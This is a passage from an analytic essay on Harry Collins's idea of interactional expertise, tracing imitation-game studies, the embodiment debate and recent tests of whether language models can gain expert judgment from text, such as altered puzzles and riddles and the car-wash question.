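*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) gives an example from these games. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind player answered that tennis players are often badly placed to tell, because they aren't usually looking along the line, and that even a line judge couldn't detect a one-millimetre gap. The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood. The judges knew this and had instructions to ask only about adult life.

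The difference between 86 and 13 per cent may partly reflect the judges' skill. Rodrigo Ribeiro and a colleague, Lima, pointed out that colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can catch a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Judges from the majority may not know of a similar question to ask. Collins and Evans reply that knowing what the other group believes is itself interactional expertise, and that a pretender still has to give plausible answers. This is fair, but easy questions are easier to answer plausibly, so a high pass rate doesn't by itself show deep understanding.

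An independent experiment was less favourable to the hypothesis. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at traffic lights. Each person did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers gave the 32 descriptions, one at a time, to 221 judges, who had to decide whether each was genuine without being able to ask questions.

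The researchers measured the judges' accuracy with d′, defined as z(H) − z(F). H is the share of genuine descriptions that judges call genuine, F is the share of fakes they call genuine, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means judges can't tell genuine descriptions from fakes. For a judge who favours neither answer, a d′ of 0.67 means being right about 63 per cent of the time, and 0.94 means about 68 per cent.

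| Judges | Detecting sighted people who pretend to be blind (d′) | Detecting blind people who pretend to be sighted (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (may be chance) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The sighted judges did better than chance in the right-hand column, which they should not have done if blind people had fully absorbed the language of the sighted. This is evidence against the strong hypothesis, but it is not decisive. Seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, unlike the Cardiff players, and all eight gave their genuine account first, which may have affected the second. Describing what one looks at while crossing a road is hard for someone who has never seen, but the original hypothesis implied that such a person could learn to do it.

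The mobility specialists had taught blind people to get around for 13 years on average. They were not reliably better than other sighted judges at recognising genuine accounts by blind people, since the difference in scores (0.68 versus 0.44) could be chance. The researchers didn't test whether the specialists could pass as blind themselves. Even so, the result suggests that years of working with a group may teach a person less about its members' experience than one would expect.

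The blind judges scored low in the right-hand column, often accepting descriptions of sighted street-crossing that sighted judges could tell were fake. People who have all learned about a practice second-hand may therefore be poor at catching one another's mistakes about it.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins played the pretender in another game. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to most of the conferences of the gravitational-wave physicists he was studying. He found that he could talk physics with them fluently, though he had never built apparatus or done calculations in the field.

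A gravitational-wave physicist emailed the same seven technical questions to Collins, who is not a physicist, and to another physicist in the field. One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive in all directions. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

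The rules of the test helped Collins. They banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to consider only the technical substance. Hiding Collins's biography makes sense in a test of understanding, but the ban on mathematics removed much of what physicists do. The test also involved only seven pairs of answers, and a weak set from the real physicist would have made Collins look better. Collins relates that Alan Sokal, a physicist and critic of sociologists of science, was struck by his skill but thought that more ambitious research on science would need a fuller grasp of physics.

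An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, gives a better idea of what interactional expertise can do. LIGO is an American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers in arms four kilometres long. Relying on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins argued that Barish didn't understand noise well enough to build such large detectors with confidence. Noise is any disturbance that could hide a gravitational wave or be mistaken for one.

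Barish had a strong reply. A prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so arms a hundred times longer would change by a hundred times as much, with the same noise. He said the rest was engineering and ruled out a large unknown source of noise.

When Collins wrote up the conversation, he challenged readers at this point to work out what he should say next. A reader could follow Barish's explanation and still have no answer. Collins's next question was whether the prototype had used power recycling, which returns light to the detector to build up a stronger beam. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO needed power recycling if all it needed was extra length. Barish explained that the larger detector needed more light to overcome the noise caused by light arriving as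 separate photons.

Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration and so be missing from the prototype's measurements. "Of course," Barish said. He added that this would be technical rather than fundamental noise, and that technical noise is boring and takes hard work to remove.

Collins had found a weak point in Barish's argument, which assumed that a result from one configuration would hold in another. The alignment researcher in the invented case needs the same skill to ask whether a good score on his test scenarios will hold outside them. But finding a weak point in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. Barish's confidence turned out to be justified when LIGO reached its planned sensitivity about five years later.

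Collins thought that even a creditable performance in this argument gave him no right to a say in technical decisions, more because of the two men's roles than their knowledge. Barish had to act on his judgment and take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. Scientists in Barish's position have already accepted some chance of being wrong, even if they haven't said so. Collins held that decisions in such specialised science should stay with them.

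He suggested a possible exception where the public is at risk. If strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines, an outsider fluent in the physics might have a larger role, because he could point out uncertainties that the scientists had come to disregard. Collins and Evans later explained that the danger shouldn't change what physicists believe about the waves, but might change how they report their doubts. A doubt too small to justify more physics research could still justify caution when lives are at stake. On this view, a safety reviewer who can't overrule the engineers may still be useful, because she can make them state their doubts to whoever has to decide.

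Collins's fluency had limits. He later tried to use it to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and ended up in another heated disagreement with the physicists. He and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided. He has also said that he tried and failed to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors through immersion.

### Managers and reviewers

The argument matters beyond sociology because organisations already let people judge work they don't do. Managers of large scientific projects have to choose between technologies they couldn't build, and the people who can build them have to respect those choices. Peer reviewers have rarely done the exact work they assess. Collins observed high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where nobody did calculations or experiments. The members talked, and at most they reported the results of such work.

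Francis Halzen, for example, started and directed IceCube, a 270-million-dollar instrument that uses a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole to detect particles called neutrinos. He is a theoretician with no special skill in building such instruments, and he had never been to the South Pole when Collins and Evans wrote about him in 2016. But he often visited the laboratory near his university that made the components, because he needed to talk to the engineers.

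Such cases don't show that talk alone is enough. Most scientific managers and reviewers have done research of some kind, and Collins and Evans aren't sure whether to class managers as people who have learned a field's language or as experts who apply experience from other work. Back of Mind's recent essay *faking versus making* asks how a sociologist's understanding differs from that of a laboratory head who hasn't run an experiment for ten years. One difference is that the laboratory head used to run experiments and may remember how they go wrong. Institutions can also rely on reviewers with poor judgment, so the existence of peer review doesn't prove that reviewers judge well.

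### Whether understanding needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, held that people become experts through bodily practice. He argued that computers can't be intelligent because they have no bodies, and he held that people can't understand a practice they have never performed.

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered him with the case of Madeleine, who was blind and almost totally disabled from birth. The neurologist Oliver Sacks reported that she spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person could learn language without a typical human body, but still thought that computers couldn't be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

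*Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without such a body. Collins's reply to Dreyfus rests on this distinction. If Dreyfus's claim about bodies held for individuals, someone unable to sit could never know what a chair was.

Evan Selinger, a philosopher who joined the debate on Dreyfus's side, objected that Madeleine had a body, with a sense of front and back, and could extrapolate from what she had felt to experiences she had never had. Ribeiro and Lima added that she knew hunger and thirst, and that her carers fed her, washed her and carried her around. Collins and Evans accept for the sake of argument that she had more than a minimal body, but ask how she could have learned to talk about other people's lives if not from conversation.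 But they admit that Sacks wrote about her for a different purpose and is not a reliable source on this point.

The reply works better for people than for machines. If Madeleine extrapolated from hunger and touch, her case can't show what something that has never felt either could learn. Collins has since conceded that he agreed with Lenat too quickly. Madeleine had a brain that evolved in a species with human bodies, an advantage a computer doesn't start with. He considers it an open question whether engineers can build something with the same capacity to learn.

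Language models now speak fluently without having bodies, which answers part of that question. In 2016 Collins described fluent speech by computers as "a distant dream". Dreyfus's followers can still say that the models don't understand what they are talking about, but they can no longer cite a lack of fluency as evidence.

### Whether it helps to be near the work

Ribeiro, who did his doctorate under Collins and Evans, has studied how new mining operatives learn their jobs. He distinguishes between talking about a practice, being close enough to watch it (which he calls "physical contiguity"), and doing it. He and Lima argue that a person's abilities and understanding depend on which of these they have experienced. They also say there is no example of anyone gaining interactional expertise from talk alone. Collins passed his own test only after many visits to gravitational-wave detectors.

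Collins and Evans agree that people learn a field's language faster when they can see the work, and faster still when they can do some of it. They deny that seeing is necessary, and cite the blind players, who couldn't have watched tennis as adults. They also doubt that the visits taught Collins much physics directly. A visitor to LIGO sees miles of concrete covers, some steel tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins doesn't understand. The visits helped mainly by giving him chances to talk to physicists.

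One exception was a visit to TAMA, a smaller detector in Tokyo that suffered from unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the tube that held the laser beam. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the stray-light explanation. It changed Sanders's mind, even though he hadn't shaken the tube himself. Collins can't remember whether he had shaken it either.

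The story shows that one person can pass a physical finding to another in words. However, Sanders already knew a lot about beam tubes and noise, and perhaps only someone with that background could have seen why the shaking mattered. Collins and Evans are probably right that being near the work isn't strictly necessary, but an organisation choosing a safety reviewer needs to know how much worse her judgment will be without it. Ribeiro's work is more relevant to that question, though his evidence that trainees found site visits helpful doesn't measure the difference.

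### How much immersion is enough

Other critics object that the concept of interactional expertise is too vague. Selinger and Mix argued in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins undermined the concept's value by treating activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equals in knowledge. Goddiksen found that Collins and Evans defined both interactional and contributory expertise inconsistently and more vaguely than necessary.

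Plaisance and Kennedy thought the working standard for interactional expertise was too strict, because an imitation game might be impossibly hard to pass. They wanted to count anyone who could interact "interestingly and productively" with experts, partly so that more people could have a say in research. They could cite Collins and Evans's first published definition, from 2002, which required only enough expertise to interact interestingly with scientists and carry out a sociological analysis.

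Collins and Evans reply that they wrote that definition to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously. They fear that a loose standard would admit people who only believe they understand a field. Their test case is parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, but they hadn't spent time among the researchers and couldn't tell which papers researchers took seriously. In *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, Reyes-Galindo and Duarte similarly argue against Goddiksen that people don't acquire a research field's tacit knowledge in a classroom.

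Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has taken part in the experts' conversation, and whether the person knows, without having it explained, which publications are credible. They don't require the person to pass an imitation game, but they would ask what kinds of question the person would fail in an ideal one, and whether those failures matter for the judgment at hand.

These criteria still rely heavily on opinion, and the mobility specialists' results suggest that time spent with a group is a poor measure of understanding. Asking which failures matter is more useful. The payment company's manager may be able to judge whether a recovery was suspiciously quick without knowing how to repair a database. But if he doesn't know that errors normally fall gradually, he shouldn't be the one to close the incident.

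### What carries over to machines

Some people have learned to reason well about things they have never done, so a language model's lack of experience restoring a payment service or running a laboratory doesn't by itself rule out good judgment about either. The evidence from people supports this modest claim much better than it supports the strong interactional hypothesis.

But an imitation game is a weaker test for a model than for a person. The judges decide whether answers sound like those of a group member, not whether the pretender would make good decisions. A blind person who answers well about line calls most likely understands them, because people have few other ways to produce such an answer. Developers train a model to predict what people write, so it might sound like an expert even when its judgment is poor. A better test would give the model something like Barish's argument, with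 a flaw that nobody has yet described in print, and see whether it asks about power recycling.

The people in the human cases could also question experts and keep up with a changing field. Collins and Thorne object that language models cannot take part in much of that conversation.

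## Does reading the written record give a model an expert's judgment?

For a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor who rejected the basis of their work. It argued against detectors like LIGO's, which send laser beams through tubes emptied of air. One of the physicists praised the clear figures and said the man knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all chose to ignore the paper.

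In an article accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese* in February 2026, Collins and Thorne use this episode to argue that language models can't yet learn an expert's judgment from the written record. They give eight reasons why the physicists ignored the paper. Collins supplied the first from his own understanding of how scientists learn what to read, and the physicists gave the other seven.

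| Why the physicists ignored the paper | What a model would need to reach the same view |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | The assumptions that physicists absorb during a doctorate |
| The style seemed wrong in ways that are hard to specify | Many examples of mainstream and fringe papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | A record of what people in the field read |
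| They had never heard of the author | A record of who takes part in the field |
| They had not come across this article or a similar one by him | His earlier papers, and any response to them |
| He had achieved little in science | His career record, and a sense of what counts as achievement |
| The same few people kept turning up as authors and in the citations | Citation data, and a sense of how much is too much |
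| It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, past its sell-by date | The history of that dispute |

Collins and Thorne call these criteria almost entirely tacit, and say that physicists learn them mostly through talk in small, closed groups. That seems too strong, because the physicists could state seven of the reasons when Collins asked. In his terms, much of this is relational knowledge. A model with a search tool could look up the professor's publications and who cites them. It would have more trouble deciding when those facts justify dismissing a paper. Collins and Thorne point out that someone could build an index of self-citation, but that it would be hard to say what score should rule a paper out.

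Some of the reasons also depend on who gives them. If a physicist has gone to the field's conferences for twenty years and has never heard of an author, that is evidence about the author. A language model has read so widely that it may well have come across the author, along with thousands of others whom physicists ignore. It would have to infer from indirect signs which authors physicists have heard of.

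Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of written physics. They think physicists would be uncomfortable relying on these criteria, because every radical idea is rare at first and the statistics would count against it. Physicists do make exceptions, as when they considered Joe Weber's claim that an older type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

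The episode shows how physicists decide what to read, but not how often they are right. One of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and people who ignore a paper seldom find out what they missed. Collins and Thorne also don't report giving the paper to a language model, which might have ignored it too.

### Knowledge that has not reached print

Collins and Thorne think new knowledge usually starts as talk among a few people, often beside the equipment. In their account, others dispute the new ideas, most of the ideas fail, and the rest gradually become a consensus that people write down. For example, builders of the TEA laser copied its short lead from one another before it was common knowledge that the lead had to be short because of inductance.

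If this is right, models should do best on settled questions and worst where knowledge is newest. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking, because politically directed research could change what the literature contains. They didn't run a matching test on a question that experts had settled only in conversation.

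Safety work often involves knowledge that is new in this sense. When the payment engineer begins to suspect that failing requests no longer reach the error counter, she may tell a colleague long before anyone writes it down.

### Whether models have even interactional expertise

People who know Collins's work often say that models have interactional but not contributory expertise, meaning that they can talk about a job but can't do it. You On AI Field Guide's *Interactional Expertise*, an anonymous web page, says models do have interactional expertise because they can read more of a field's literature than any practitioner. Back of Mind more cautiously asks whether reading huge amounts of text gives a machine something like Collins's grasp of gravitational-wave physics, and whether this would carry over to situations that nobody has written about. It predicts that the gap between talking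 and contributing will matter less in mathematics, where new theorems follow from old ones, than in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns accepted results.

Collins holds that a person can learn to judge a practice from language alone, which he calls interactional expertise, but only by taking part in a group's conversation. He doubts that reading the internet is a good enough substitute. His position is therefore stronger than the usual one, because he questions whether models have had the socialisation that even interactional expertise requires.

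Collins gives his reasons in the 2024 paper, which divides a person's upbringing into three stages. In the family, a child learns to speak and acquires its first moral ideas. School adds written language and some technical concepts. Higher education or an apprenticeship then brings the young adult into a specialist group. A model starts partway through the school stage and learns by reading the internet.

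Collins thinks people learn well because the groups that teach them are restricted. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time. If they used a different word each day, the child would never learn to name things and, he speculates, might never acquire the idea of truth. Research groups similarly admit few people and ignore most of what others publish. He imagines a newborn who can read and has only the internet to learn from. Even with human consciousness, he argues, this child would not form a stable picture of the world.

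The comparison is less convincing for models, because pretraining rewards a network for telling sources apart. The text of a crank's paper tends to continue differently from that of a mainstream one. Collins accepts that models may separate groups statistically, but sees no guarantee that the statistics match the groups' standing in society. This is a fair point, since a model can tell two groups apart without favouring the more reliable one. Developers have to supply some of that preference after pretraining.

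Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that many claims about models' command of language rest on a related, unjustified assumption that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Collins finds a similar mistake in a popular guide to ChatGPT, whose author treated the model's training text as roughly the sum of human knowledge.

The fringe paper may not be a fair test of interactional expertise, though. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and passed an imitation game as one of them. Yet he and Thorne write that he lacked something needed to make the physicists' judgments, because he had never apprenticed in physics as a whole. If Collins would have struggled with the fringe paper, a model could struggle with it and still have as much interactional expertise as he does.

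### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a television game. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should accept. Box A had a one in three chance of holding the car. That chance hasn't changed, because the host can always find a goat to show. Box B therefore holds the car two times in three.

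In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors. ChatGPT still advised switching, though the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne think that the models had absorbed online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. They doubt that the models had become better at reasoning.

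To test this explanation, they needed a version of the problem that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who agree to play the game, again with a car and two goats. All 20 advised switching to B. A few said the apocalypse didn't change the mathematics, and none mentioned that survivors might prefer a goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a goat behind it two times in three, or ask for the goat behind C if the rules allow it.

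Collins and Thorne also asked people the question, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. Fourteen replied. Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no reason for their answer and two who got caught up in disputing the original solution. The other ten all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, though two of them got the odds wrong.

Excluding four people favours the human group, but it can't explain the gap between people and models. If all four counted as failures, ten of the 14 people would still have thought of the goat's value, compared with none of the 20 models.

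Other features of the test matter more. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, so when they got the same puzzle with an apocalypse added, they had good reason to think the apocalypse mattered. The models had no such hint. Collins and Thorne don't explain how they chose the people, and one person ended an answer with "It's about context, innit?", which is close to Collins and Thorne's own view. The models were also less varied than they look, because 14 of the 20 came from four companies. The paper reports one answer from each model.

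"Switch" is also not exactly wrong, because survivors who agree to play the Monty Hall game may well have agreed that the car is the prize. A better answer would point out that the choice depends on what the contestant wants. Twenty models failed to do this, including some built to reason at length, so the experiment did find a weakness in the models of early 2025, which are now several generations old.

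### Altered puzzles and newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the apocalypse question on newer models, but researchers have tried similar puzzles. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrote a version of Monty Hall with a car and two sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, because a billionaire has lost it and will pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the two doors the contestant didn't choose, picking at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

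The contestant should stay with her door. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he would have shown the ordinary sheep only half the time. Her door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car. Several models still advised switching. This mistake is stronger evidence than the answers to the apocalypse question because the puzzle states what the contestant wants.

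Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96 per cent on 50 textbook probability problems but only 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 per cent on the counterintuitive problems. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average.

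Collins and Thorne call one cause of such mistakes "overshadowing". People have written so much about a famous problem that a model gives the famous answer even when a small change to the problem makes that answer absurd. In an example they take from Nikhil Anand, a cat is already dead when it goes into a box with a radioactive isotope. GPT-4o put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's cat.

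*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered riddles. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent on the originals.

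Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40 per cent of each original riddle, some models could continue many of them almost word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop for 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

Fascendini and colleagues tested the models with extended reasoning off, which probably made them look worse. Avena and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped on the counterintuitive problems, and *PHANTOM RECALL* found that it helped but did not close the gap. Performance also varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally. None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

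The payment outage has the same structure as an altered riddle. In many incident reports, an engineer rolled back a bad release, and the rollback nearly always worked. Only the quick recovery suggests that this case may be different.

### Whether models improve only when people write

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two, because people would have discussed it. If a later model solved the puzzle, that would not show that the discussion was the reason, since a model that had become better at reasoning would also solve it. Problems that nobody had discussed when developers trained the model are a more informative test.

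In one such problem, which spread online in early 2026, someone wants to wash their car and must decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a social media post whose author had tried it on four chatbots, all of which answered "walk". The question then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

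Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to models available through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Eleven of the 53 answered correctly on a single attempt, and five did so ten times out of ten. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 per cent correctly chose to drive. Two of the five reliable models, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in 2025, so they probably didn't learn the answer from discussion of the question. However, one model gave the right answer for a bad reason, choosing to drive because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

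Discussion of the carwash question didn't quickly improve models' answers either. In May 2026, chorrocks scored 51 further runs in *The Carwash Test, Part II* and counted 11 clear passes and 21 failures, with the rest in between. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. These results don't refute Collins and Thorne, because many of these models had probably finished training before people began discussing the question.

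Two other studies suggest that the models had the necessary knowledge but often failed to use it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that six of seven models preferred walking, and that changing the stated distance affected their answers more than changing the goal did. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all 20 trials when a reasoning instruction was part of a long prompt from a working product. It passed all 100 trials when given the reasoning instruction alone, with no training about car washes in between.

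Models have also solved new problems of familiar kinds. *Darmok* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the final of a cryptic crossword championship on the day of the event, getting all 30 answers right in 5 minutes 38 seconds. The human winner took 10 minutes 5 seconds. The model may have been trained on thousands of older crosswords, but people had not yet had time to discuss this one.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives results for Snowflake puzzles, a relative of sudoku that a computer program generates. In April 2026, three leading models solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, three newer models solved almost all of a hard set. The two sets came from different versions of the generator, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, the improvement seems more likely to have come from training by trial and error on puzzles a computer can check than from new writing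 about Snowflakes.

These results count against Collins and Thorne's flat claim that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions. Elsewhere in the article, they accept that changes in design and training can improve models. They also report a success that their explanation doesn't account for. Collins gave ChatGPT a Monty Hall puzzle with opaque doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and it handled this perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

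A narrower version of their claim fits the evidence better. Models can now solve new crosswords and Snowflake puzzles very well, and it is obvious what kind of problem each of these is. Models do worse when a problem looks like one familiar kind but belongs to another. Experienced people also misjudge such problems, though the crew leader above the basement fire noticed the mismatch in time.

### Thirteen kinds of failure

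Collins, Thorne and two colleagues extended the argument in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (June 2026). They sort models' failures into 13 kinds and attribute them mainly to where models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, roughly a model's ability to assess its own knowledge. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

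Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) also says that models lack a "classroom sensibility", meaning what children learn about when information is reliable, when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. It says models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a sound basis. The apocalypse test fits this description because all 20 models gave firm advice without asking what the contestant wanted. This tendency would be a serious fault in safety work, where people often need to hear that nobody knows yet whether a system is safe.

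The paper gives an example of each of the 13 kinds of failure. The examples show that these failures occur, but not how common they are, whether newer models share them, or whether they all have the same cause. A developer might reduce a model's habit of answering everything by rewarding it for admitting uncertainty, without changing what it reads.

Collins had already faced the objection that such examples go out of date. In the 2024 paper, he described asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his, but one didn't exist and two were other people's books with altered titles. An anonymous reviewer replied that a newer version no longer did this. Collins answered that anyone who thinks the problem is solved should explain how, since otherwise the developers may have fixed one example and left the tendency in place. This is a reasonable request, but a model can improve without its developers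 explaining why.

Collins also admitted that he had not kept up with the technical side of AI and "wouldn't have a hope" in an imitation game on the subject. By his own standard, he is judging AI as an outsider to the discussions among its experts, though he can claim expertise in the human knowledge he compares it to.

### Letting models into the conversation

If the problem is that models don't hear experts talk, developers could record those conversations and train models on them. Collins and Thorne agree that the technology is ready or nearly so, but they think doing this without some structure would be dangerous. Expert groups control who joins them and which ideas they take seriously. A constant stream of recorded speech from everyone would have no such boundaries, and developers could not correct it all afterwards.

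They also think the order of learning matters. A model exposed to gravitational-wave meetings would lack a general training in physics, as Collins did when he arrived. They suggest exposing models to speech in stages, as people are through family, school and profession. This would also let researchers run experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with children.

These are good reasons not to train a model on everybody's conversations, but much weaker reasons not to give it one team's records. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation, provided that the people know one another from meeting face to face. By that definition, the payment company's incident channel, which is closed to outsiders, could be part of the spoken exchange that they say models can't reach. But the company can now give a model years of these messages, along with meeting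 transcripts and incident reports. The model would already have a broad grounding in computing, though mostly from text.

Such records leave a lot out. Allspaw interviewed the Etsy engineers and also read their messages and logs, and Maguire found that public incident reports rarely explain trade-offs. The payment engineer might leave her incident open without typing a reason, and a model reading the channel later would find only an unexplained delay.

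Records also contain mistaken theories, often from capable people. Avena and colleagues added wrong suggestions to their probability problems and tested how models responded. A bare wrong answer reduced accuracy by 11 per cent on average, and a wrong answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7 per cent. When the argument came from a real mistake by a good model, accuracy fell by 34 per cent. A plausible but wrong theory in an incident channel might mislead a model in the same way, whereas a new engineer gradually learns whose theories to trust.

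*Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) gives some reason to think that models can learn from other people's exchanges. The researchers trained language models on simulated records of agents interacting in a route-planning task. The models coped better in situations that an expert working alone would rarely get into, presumably because the records showed the expert helping a less skilled partner out of them. Representing how expert each agent was also helped, as the title indicates. This supports Collins and Thorne's view that exposure needs structure, but the models learned without taking part. Also, unlike the rival laser builders, the simulated agents had no reason to withhold what they knew.

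A company could test this by giving its engineers' messages and meeting transcripts to one copy of a model and only the published manuals to another. It would then ask both copies about each new incident before anyone knew the cause. If the first copy flagged the right incidents as suspicious more often than the second, it would have learned some of the engineers' judgment from those records.

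## What unstated knowledge do models pick up from text and examples?

A model trained on a team's messages might learn to flag the same incidents as the engineers do. Its answers alone wouldn't show whether it had picked up the pattern that makes engineers doubt a quick recovery or had memorised a few old incidents that resemble the new one. The philosopher Céline Budding (2025) describes a way to tell these apart in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that Martin Davies defined in 1990.

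### One cause for many answers

Davies's sense of tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if somebody has stored the rule in it, as Douglas Lenat did with Cyc, a hand-built collection of facts and rules. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might be using the ears or the pupils, and its correct answers fit a rule about either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody stored the rule in it but some structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes.

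Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". Semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to mean something, as words do. Causal systematicity requires one internal mechanism to handle every sentence that depends on the same fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail this condition. Syntactic structure requires the network's internal versions of those sentences to share a property that sends them all to that mechanism.

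Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. "Coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks the lists are similar enough to activate the same mechanism.

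Her evidence for the second condition comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it got a fact wrong, then restored parts of that activity one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. They used the results to choose where to edit the weights. After one edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits generally also changed answers to reworded questions and mostly left unrelated answers alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit should have changed only one of them.

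Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to rewordings, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng's method may not show where a fact is stored. The third condition also has little independent support, because Budding relies partly on the same edits to show that similar sentences follow the same path.

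Her conclusion is also narrower than a reader of Collins might assume. Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words, but anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, and GPT-J could output the location too. GPT-J's knowledge of the location is tacit in Davies's sense because an observer can't find the fact just by looking at the weights. A model could therefore have a lot of knowledge that is tacit in Davies's sense and none of the kind that Collins thinks is hard to write down.

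Davies's distinction is still useful for safety. The laser builders who copied a metal frame merely conformed to the rule "keep the lead short", and a model that flags suspicious recoveries might be doing the same. Researchers could look for a mechanism in the model that responds to overly quick recoveries, then suppress that mechanism. If the model stopped flagging such recoveries in general, and not just a few familiar ones, it had probably learned the pattern. This test would be much harder than changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower.

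### Learning a method from tutors' replies

Experts often struggle to explain their methods, so a model that could work out a method from examples and write it down would be useful. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this for maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

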